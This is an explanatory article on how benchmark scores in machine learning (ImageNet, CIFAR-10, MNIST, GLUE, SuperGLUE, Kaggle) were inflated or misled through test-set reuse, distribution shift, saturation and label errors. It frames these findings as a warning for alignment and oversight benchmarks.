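# Benchmark overfitting and leaderboard culture in machine learning as a warning for alignment evaluation

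## What benchmarks and leaderboards are, and how ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE were run

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods or models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of submissions by their benchmark score. Computer vision researchers have measured much of their progress since 2010 by scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and language researchers did the same from 2018 with GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. High scores on these benchmarks were misleading in several separate ways, though some other failures that people feared mostly did not happen. This history matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because alignment researchers have begun to build their own benchmarks.

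In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add to the usual definition of a benchmark the condition that a research community has to adopt the data and the metric as its common framework. This matters because much of the trouble with benchmarks starts when many people use the same test.

### Training, validation and test data

A machine-learning model learns from examples. For an image classifier, each example is a picture with its correct label, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Accuracy on the training pictures is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, because a large enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set. They use the validation set, which language researchers often call the development set, to choose settings such as the model's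 size, how fast it learns and when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it only to estimate performance on new data.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reasoning behind that estimate. It treats the test set as a random sample of n examples from an underlying distribution of labelled examples. Nobody can compute the model's true error rate, p, over that whole distribution, but the test error, the share of the sample that the model gets wrong, estimates it. Each sampled example has probability p of being one the model gets wrong, so the test error equals p on average, and its typical distance from p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 test images that distance is at most half a percentage point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point at worst. Smaller test sets give wider intervals. For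 example, on a SuperGLUE task with 146 test examples, a model that gets 90% of them right has an interval of roughly ±5 points.

The argument holds only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the new data and the model is independent of the test examples. The second condition is why a validation set cannot double as a test set. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and are all scored on the same 10,000 images, the best of them will score near 81% by luck alone. Reporting 81% for that model would overstate its accuracy, and it would score about 80% on a fresh test set.

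On a leaderboard, the benchmark's organisers score the models, rather than the researchers who built them. The organisers usually publish the test inputs but keep the labels private. Teams upload their predictions to a server, which returns a score and a place on a public list. Results from different laboratories can then be compared directly, and nobody has to trust a rival's code. However, each score also reveals a little about the test set, and a team that changes its model in response has started to use the test set for validation.

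### The common task method

American speech and language researchers adopted this way of working in the 1980s, after a long period in which funders had lost confidence in them. Centre Cournot's *Why HLT Works* (2015), a set of lecture slides, illustrates that loss of confidence with the work of John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive. In 1966 Pierce chaired the ALPAC committee, whose report to the National Academy of Sciences was critical of machine translation. Three years later he published a sceptical letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". A brief AI boom in the late 1970s ended in another bust. According to Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Charles Wayne revived funding in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation first, and no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

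Wayne worked at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which from 1987 organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks. In a common task, the sponsor defines the task exactly, gives every team the same data, fixes the metric in advance and scores everyone's output. The LDC, a consortium that distributes language data, has preserved notes on the first speech recognition tests, in March 1987, and on four further rounds up to October 1989.

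This solved a problem of trust. A funder watching a demonstration cannot easily tell a working system from a staged one, or compare two systems whose makers tested them on different recordings. A 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the method as an attempt to insure against fraud that turned out to have a larger benefit, because it lowered the barriers to entry and sped up communication between researchers. The size of that benefit is a matter of judgement, since there is no equivalent decade without common tasks to compare against. Evaluation did become routine in computational linguistics, where papers rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s and nearly always had one ten years later.

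### ImageNet and its yearly challenge

*ImageNet* (Deng et al., 2009) introduced the database with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a hierarchy of sets of English synonyms. Deng and colleagues aimed for around 50 million images. By August 2014 the database had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014), the organisers' account of the competition that made the database famous.

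The challenge began in 2010 and used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, which the organisers chose so that none contains another. In 2012 they replaced 90 of these with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and they did not change the list after that.

The organisers found pictures by sending each category's synonyms to Flickr and other image search engines. Search engines cap the number of results, so the organisers also tried longer queries with words from the parent category, and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Many of the results were wrong, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, looked at batches of candidates next to the category's definition and marked the images that contained the object. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each category, and their agreement determined how many votes the remaining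 images needed. Images in the "Burmese cat" category, for example, needed more votes than those in "cat". When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

The workers confirmed only one label per image. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a model that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The challenge therefore allowed five answers per image and counted an error only if none of them matched the label, a measure called top-5 error. The organisers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the first answer, and a version that gave heavier penalties for confusing less similar things. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

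From 2012 to 2014, ImageNet teams had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected the validation and test images separately from the training images, using the same procedure, and divided them at random. They published the validation labels but, after the first year, withheld the test labels. Between competitions, anyone could get a test score by submitting to a server, up to twice a week. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, won by almost ten percentage points. The winning error was 6.7% in 2014 and had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired the classification track.

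Outside the competition, most researchers didn't use the server. The validation images came with their labels, so anyone could score a model on them as often as they liked. Recht and colleagues note that most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set, and Recht and colleagues themselves use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. The 50,000 validation images were separated from the 100,000 hidden test images at random, so they are nearly as good a sample. The problem is that researchers tuned their models on the same images they used to compute their reported scores.

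### GLUE: nine tasks and one number

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) gave language researchers a counterpart to ImageNet in April 2018. Most language systems of the time did a single task, and Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted to encourage models that could apply what they learned on one task to others. They built GLUE's nine English tasks from existing datasets that the field already considered challenging, and deliberately included some tasks with very little training data, where a model that learned only from that task would struggle.

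| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Is the film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
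| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with a noun in place of its pronoun? | 634 | 146 |

The data owners for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI supplied test labels that had never been public. A team ran its system on the test inputs and uploaded the answers to the GLUE website. The website returned a score for each task and a plain average over all nine, which decided the system's leaderboard position.

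GLUE's overall score is a plain average, with WNLI and QQP each counting for a ninth of the total. One more correct answer on WNLI therefore moves the overall score about as much as 2,700 more on QQP. None of the first systems beat 65.1% on WNLI, the score that anyone can get by always giving the more common answer. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of such general-purpose benchmarks, describes how the language-processing community still came to treat GLUE as a general marker of its progress. The averaging doesn't support that interpretation, which rests on the choice of tasks and the word "general" in the benchmark's name.

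### SuperGLUE: a harder replacement after one year

The original GLUE paper reported a best average score of 70.0 and concluded that solving the benchmark was beyond the methods of the day. Researchers then built models that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text before training on each task. BERT, Google's model of this kind, scored 80.2. By early July 2019 the top entry had reached 88.4, just above an estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans, which left GLUE little room to show further progress.

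For the replacement, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, put out an open call and received about 30 proposals. Many failed on licences, complicated formats or lack of headroom. On the remainder the authors ran a BERT-based system and a group of human annotators, and they dropped any task that was too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for the machine. Eight tasks survived. RTE came over from GLUE, as did the pronoun puzzles behind WNLI in a new format. The other six were:

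- BoolQ: yes/no questions that people had typed into Google
- COPA: picking the likelier cause or effect of an event
- MultiRC: questions whose answers draw on several sentences of a paragraph
- ReCoRD: filling in a missing name from a news story
- WiC: judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences
- CB: judging whether a text commits its speaker to a claim inside it

SuperGLUE also had human baselines for every task from the start. Four came from earlier papers. For the other tasks, the authors paid Mechanical Turk workers to complete a short training phase and then label a sample of the test set. Humans averaged 89.8 and the strongest BERT-based system 71.5, a gap of about 18 points. The authors had picked the tasks partly because they were hard for BERT, so a different kind of model might have started closer to the human score. SuperGLUE kept GLUE's server and plain average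 of task scores but made the rules stricter. Teams could not use even the unlabelled test inputs during development, and they could submit at most twice a day and six times a month.

### Why interpretability and oversight researchers want benchmarks

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its answers. For any input, a network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations, which no programmer chose and nobody can read directly. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to detect some property, such as whether the input sentence is true. Another is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can name. They have often supported such methods with striking examples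 they chose themselves, which leaves an outsider in roughly the same position as Pierce in 1969. A shared benchmark would test rival methods on the same model and the same question. The hard part is ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge a method's output, because nobody can look into a large network and see the right explanation the way a crowd worker can see a cat in a photograph.

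Oversight researchers study how to catch and correct false, harmful or deceptive behaviour in AI systems. This is fairly simple when the supervisor understands the work better than the system does. Scalable oversight methods let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems, for example by having two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of the judge. Researchers also build monitors, which read what an AI system writes or does and flag anything suspicious. A developer who plans to rely on a monitor needs to know how much it misses and whether another monitor would catch more. Confirmed real cases are too few and too varied to settle that, so researchers construct cases in which they already know the answer. A benchmark is a collection of such cases with a scoring rule.

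### Four ways a score can mislead

If a new model beats an old one by three points on a benchmark, there are at least four reasons not to take the gain at face value, and they require different checks.

The simplest problem is test-set reuse. If earlier scores on the same test set guided the design of a new model, part of the model's gain may be specific to those examples. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it would show up as a smaller gain on fresh examples from the same source.

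A benchmark can saturate even when nobody has tuned anything on the test set. Near the ceiling, the remaining errors may be mostly due to wrong labels, ambiguous questions and chance. In that case, a three-point difference in score no longer shows which system is better. The remedy is a harder or cleaner test, since more examples of the same kind would not help much.

An annotation artifact is a pattern that people unintentionally create when making a dataset and that predicts the correct label. A model that exploits one can gain three points without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Testing it on new examples made the same way won't expose this, because they contain the same pattern. Its score will fall only when it is tested on examples without the pattern.

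Competition for rank affects which problems researchers take up, how many variants they try, which results they publish and how much they spend. According to Wohnig and colleagues, companies reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for top scores on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. A three-point gain may be real and still come from a larger budget, even if the paper credits a better idea.

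## Whether reusing a test set inflates its scores

Hundreds of papers report results on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that tuning and unpublished trials have probably added thousands more evaluations, each of which may have influenced the next model. In theory, this reuse can inflate scores enormously. Researchers who checked newly collected test sets and the records of old competitions found much less adaptive overfitting than the theory allows. Scores on the new test sets did fall a long way, but adaptive overfitting was not the main reason.

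### The error bound for models fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that for one model and n test items, the probability that the model's test error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Now suppose that researchers test k models, all of which they chose before seeing any test results. The probability that at least one model is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities, so it is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the researchers will accept, and solving for ε gives:

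ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 models, 50,000 images and a 5% risk, ε is about 1 percentage point, so there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores are within a point of their true values. For a single model ε is 0.6 points, and for a million models it is 1.3. The number of models has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm.

### What changes when scores guide the next model

This derivation assumes that the models are independent of the test items. If a researcher looks at the first model's score before building the second, the second model depends on the test items, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

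One way to repair the argument is to count every model the researcher might have built. A score on n items can take n + 1 different values. If the researcher reacts to scores by some fixed rule, that rule could have led to up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) models by round k. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this count. The rule determines the whole set of models in advance, so the bound applies to it. But replacing k with this count turns ln k into roughly k·ln n, so the possible error now grows with √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, √(k/n) is about 14 percentage points.

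That is only an upper limit, and a real researcher might never get near it. However, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple procedure whose gain does grow at this rate. Suppose that a leaderboard has n hidden yes/no labels. A competitor who knows nothing about the task can then do the following:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

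With 4,000 items, a random list typically scores within about 0.8 points of 50%, and the lists that beat chance average about 50.6%. If the competitor starts with 1,000 lists and keeps the roughly 500 that beat chance, a majority vote combines their small advantages and, by a rough calculation, scores about 61%. On items outside the leaderboard it would still score 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

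The "14 points" above leaves out a constant. With the constant included, the rough estimate for 1,000 random lists and 50,000 yes/no labels is a gain of about 3 points, which is still large compared with the differences that papers report. The procedure needs very little adaptivity, since only the last submission depends on earlier scores. As Mania and colleagues note, it resembles the ordinary practice of combining the best of many models into one, so an honest team could do something like it by accident.

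### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues looked for this kind of damage by collecting new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and scoring existing models on them. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, so researchers had probably tuned more models on it, and one might have expected more adaptive overfitting there.

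The new images had to come from a distribution as close as possible to that of the old ones. For CIFAR-10, the team drew them from Tiny Images, the larger collection its creators had used, and matched the keywords within each class. The creators had paid students to check the labels, and two of the paper's authors, both graduate students, did the same for the new images. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for images uploaded at about the same time as the originals and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with nearly the original instructions.

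At least ten workers saw each ImageNet candidate. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as belonging to its class, which roughly measures how easy the image is to recognise. The team mixed original validation images into the grids to estimate the spread of selection frequencies in each class, then picked ten new images per class with the same spread. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had 10,000 new images for ImageNet. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000.

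To interpret the results, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set, S, and on the new one, S′, into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L stands for the error rate, and D and D′ are the distributions behind the old and new test sets.

- The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the effect of fitting the model to the particular items in the old test set.
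- The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new kinds of images.
- The generalization gap, L(D′) − L(S′), is chance in the choice of new images, since nobody had tuned a model on them.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
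|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

These are top-1 accuracies. In top-5 accuracy, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, equivalent to about five years of progress on the benchmark. Chance can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images the generalization gap should be within 2 points even at 99.99% confidence.

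For a single model, there is no way to tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. The comparison between models is more informative. On both benchmarks, new accuracy was close to a straight-line function of old accuracy (in per cent):

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A CIFAR-10 model with 90% on the old test set should therefore get 1.69 × 90 − 72.7 = 79.4% on the new one, a loss of 10.6 points. A model with 98% should get 92.9%, losing only 5.1 points. An 8-point improvement on the old images thus corresponds to a 13.5-point improvement on the new ones.

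Adaptive overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern. The better models are mostly the later ones, whose designers had more past scores to learn from. If part of their lead came from fitting particular test images, that part would vanish on new images. Their scores would then drop more than those of earlier models, and the slope would tend to fall below 1.

How far the slope exceeds 1 is weaker evidence, though, because harder images alone can produce a steep line. In a simple model from the paper, each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer is the area under a bell curve up to skill minus difficulty. Making every image harder by the same amount moves every classifier equally far along the curve, but this lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points near 98% than near 85%. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. On the bell curve's scale, the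 seven models that Recht and colleagues list in their main text all lose between 0.42 and 0.47 units. The evidence against adaptive overfitting is therefore that the most heavily tuned models lost no more on this scale than the oldest ones.

The slope would be the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Ruling out this kind of overfitting would require a new test set from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

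The distribution gap is a more likely cause of most of the drop. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. When they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set. When they sampled from all images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, it was 3.2 points lower. On the matched set, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels in all three sets had passed the same checks. The choice of images moved average accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the full range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

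### A bias in the new ImageNet test set

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that a subtle problem with the matching made the matched set harder than the original, though it was meant to be equally easy.

They explain it with a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair ones. If you flip every coin ten times and pick out the fair coins that landed heads every time, they will have the same record as the two-headed coins, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

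Ten workers' votes are a similarly noisy measure of an image's selection frequency. The Flickr pool contains many poor images, so a Flickr image that eight out of ten workers selected is quite likely to be a worse image that got eight votes by chance. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most poor images, so an ImageNet image with the same eight votes is probably better. In a simple version of the model with illustrative parameters, ten votes per image give a "matched" set in which 29% of the images follow the distribution of the unfiltered pool.

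Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier data the new images had a slightly higher average. They also found the bias in the earlier data. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was causing it.

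Reweighting the new images with the 40-worker votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those votes are still somewhat noisy, and modeling that noise reduced the drop further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may be adaptive overfitting, which the analysis can't separate from other differences between the two sets. Some may also be bias that the team didn't model, such as some workers being stricter than others.

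The correction greatly reduces the amount by which all scores could have been uniformly inflated. It also changes the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 in the original fit to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the data no longer clearly support the claim that ImageNet models gained more on new images than on old ones. A slope of 0.92 would also fit the corrected data, and would mean that 8% of each improvement on the old images failed to carry over to the new ones.

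### Kaggle competitions and the lost MNIST digits

Test data from a single random split avoid the matching problem. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has produced many such splits by randomly dividing each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. The difference between the public and private scores directly estimates adaptive overfitting.

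Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, analysed 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, accuracy on the private test items rose with accuracy on the public ones and stayed close to it. The exception was a robotics competition whose organisers confirmed that the split between public and private items was not properly random.

 

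Two more competitions showed substantial gaps among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit. One had a public test set of 90 items. The other had about 4,000 items, but these were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. In the other competitions, the gaps were typically below one point.

The study did find traces of adaptive overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first entries, the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But some of these test sets had hundreds of thousands of items, enough to make even a negligible gap statistically significant.

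Individual teams can still overfit to a public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. But when Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition on judging photo quality, the top 50 did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

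Kaggle competitions end after a limited time, but researchers have used MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, since 1994. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original scans of handwriting. They adjusted their image processing until its output matched the known MNIST training digits almost pixel for pixel, then applied it to the scans of the missing test digits.

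LeNet-5, an early neural network, got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions of the same digits, so the reconstruction made no real difference. On the 50,000 recovered digits, its error rate was 1.08%. The margins of error are 0.2 points for the official set and 0.1 for the recovered one, so chance could explain much of the difference, although the other methods tested also tended to do slightly worse on the recovered digits. The two sets also aren't perfectly alike, since just 48 people wrote nearly half of the official test digits. Even if adaptive overfitting caused the whole difference, 25 years of reuse lowered the error rate on the official set by about a quarter of a point, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a third of LeNet-5's original error rate.

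Choices between models were more reliable. For two simpler methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, the settings that did best on the official digits also did best on the recovered ones. For a basic neural network, the best size changed from 700 to 1,100 hidden units, but sizes in that range all performed about equally well.

Yadav and Bottou attribute this to pairing, which means comparing models on the same items. Suppose model A gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and model B gets 170 wrong. If only A misreads 40 of the digits and only B misreads 10, the other 9,950 have no bearing on which model is better. The 40-to-10 split is lopsided enough to conclude at 95% confidence that B is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. A's own error rate is much less certain. After only 50 experiments, its confidence interval is 2% ± 0.5 points, which includes B's 1.7%.

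### Why the damage is smaller than the theory allows

Models make similar mistakes, which is part of the answer. Mania and colleagues measured how often each pair of 66 ImageNet models was both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if models of the same accuracy made their errors independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

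Reusing a test set inflates scores less when the models are similar. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, every score goes up, so picking the highest one takes advantage of chance only on images where the models disagree. For models fixed in advance, a sharper calculation than Hoeffding's inequality allows about 257,000 models on ImageNet before the risk of a score being off by more than 1 point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models raises that number about fourfold, which is a modest gain. Extending the result to models chosen in response to earlier test scores requires a further assumption about how varied the researcher's possible models are. Similarity probably helps, but these figures don't show that it is enough to prevent inflated scores.

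The number of classes also affects how easily reuse inflates scores. With yes/no labels, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, while with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of evaluations needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, in the worst case where the attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels.

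Real attackers know more than that, so the team also tried to overfit to ImageNet. They started from a standard model with about 75% accuracy and used its confidence in each class to narrow down the likely answers. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 evaluations. By the earlier rough calculation, a majority vote over the same number of random lists would gain about 7 points on 50,000 yes/no labels. Honest researchers seem unlikely to gain by accident what took specialists 5,000 deliberate attempts. But MNIST and CIFAR-10 also held up well with only ten classes, so ImageNet's many classes can't be the whole explanation.

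Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers effectively have fewer choices than the theory assumes. The majority-vote procedure works because a competitor can submit any list of answers. Researchers instead submit the outputs of networks trained on the same images with similar algorithms, and they discard networks that fit the training images badly. The models that could realistically be tested may be few enough for something like the fixed-in-advance bound to hold. Researchers also extract less information from the test set if they respond only to clear improvements on the previous best. Blum and Hardt built this idea into a leaderboard rule called the Ladder.

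### Tuning on the test set on purpose

All of this evidence comes from looking back at what researchers happened to do. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) instead ran a controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They tested eight models on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a simplified relative of MNIST), and the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA. GLUE's official test labels are secret, so they made their own splits from the labelled data.

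For each model and dataset, they repeated one procedure 30 times. They split the data at random, trained the model with 30 random combinations of settings, and picked the combination with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between the test scores of these two picks. In total they trained 36,000 models.

| Dataset | Average gain across the eight models, in points | Runs with no gain | Change in the ranking |
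|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | None |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | None |
| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | Two neighbours swapped |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | Two neighbours swapped |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | None |

The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of model and dataset, but it can't be negative, because the winner by test score has the highest test score by definition. Its significance is therefore less informative than its size, which on average was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations. Runs differed in the data split, the settings tried and the random starting point.

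Many runs showed no gain because the same settings usually scored best on both sets, which fits the idea that researchers have few effective choices. Of the three GLUE tasks, RTE had the smallest test sets, with about 500 examples, and the largest gains. When Fregonara and colleagues scored their best CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues, the advantage of tuning on the test set was no longer distinguishable from noise.

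They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it. Their data support this only if everyone tunes on the test set. On RTE, RoBERTa beat DeBERTa by 73.6% to 73.1% when both were tuned on the validation set. If DeBERTa's developers alone had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 74.7% and taken first place.

The experiment is also milder than what happens in a research field. Random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, 30 combinations are few, and each run starts from scratch. On a real benchmark, many groups build on each other's results for years and may publish only their best variants.

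On these benchmarks, models' rankings carried over to new test data much better than their absolute scores did. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy on newly collected photographs, and reuse of the test set explained at most a small part of the difference. Rankings were less reliable where models were nearly tied. On the new images, PNASNet fell from first place to third, and NASNet rose from fourth to first.

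## How benchmarks stop telling the best models apart

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling (the highest score that its items and labels allow) and it can no longer reliably tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best systems are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling.

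A stagnated benchmark may become informative again when a better kind of model appears. Its scoring may also be faulty, as with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected correct programs. A saturated benchmark has almost no room left to show improvement, even if the next model is better.

Scores near the ceiling aren't always a problem. If the items are a good sample of some skill and the labels are right, the models have mastered the skill and researchers can move on. But models can also score this high because the benchmark covers only the easier part of the skill, and researchers can't tell from the leaderboard alone which is the case.

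### How models passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE

About a year after GLUE's launch, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on it. They hired crowd workers without special expertise, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The workers averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system on 24 May 2019, and clearly beat that system on six of the nine tasks.

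Six weeks later XLNet, a model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had overtaken the workers' average. According to Wang and colleagues, it also beat the workers on four individual tasks.

WNLI is a tiny task, one of nine in GLUE. For most of GLUE's first year, many teams submitted the more common answer for every WNLI example, which scores 65.1%. Then several groups found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. That improvement adds 2.8 points to a system's average over the nine tasks, which is more than XLNet's 1.3-point lead over the human estimate.

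GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which doesn't count towards the average. Experts wrote it to test particular points of language and logic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.42 and people 0.80. Models had improved on double negation, but they were near or below chance on some other phenomena. They had particular trouble with sentences containing "or" and with inferences such as the one from "no animals" to "no dogs".

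The comparison with people was also uneven, since models trained on up to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on much less data, to make its position more like the workers', they concluded that it still had difficulty learning such tasks from few examples.

Models passed SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8 about 20 months after the benchmark's release, though Wang and colleagues had expected the gap between models and humans to be hard to close. Google's T5 scored 88.9 within the first six months. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that a single DeBERTa model had scored 89.9 and a combination of several had scored 90.3.

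These leads are too small to show that the models were better than people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that the human scores come from small samples, such as 100 random test items per task with a majority vote among five workers. With 100 items, the human score of 89% on BoolQ has a margin of error of about ±6 points. That error alone makes the eight-task average uncertain by about ±0.8 points, which is more than either of DeBERTa's leads. The majority vote also raises the baseline above a typical worker's score, though careful experts might have scored higher still.

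### How wrong labels lower the ceiling

A model can reach 100% only by agreeing with every label, including the wrong ones. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right about every item scores 94%. A model that scores 96% must be giving some wrong answers that match wrong labels, which is quite possible if the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found a label error rate of roughly 6% in ImageNet's validation set. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them. The ImageNet organisers' own check of test images had found an error rate of only 0.3%. Part of the difference is probably due to how errors were defined, since Northcutt and colleagues also counted pictures that fit two labels.

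Wrong labels can also affect rankings, because larger networks reproduced them more often than smaller ones. On corrected labels, ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 at ImageNet's actual error rate, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the order would reverse if the share of wrongly labelled pictures were 6 points higher.

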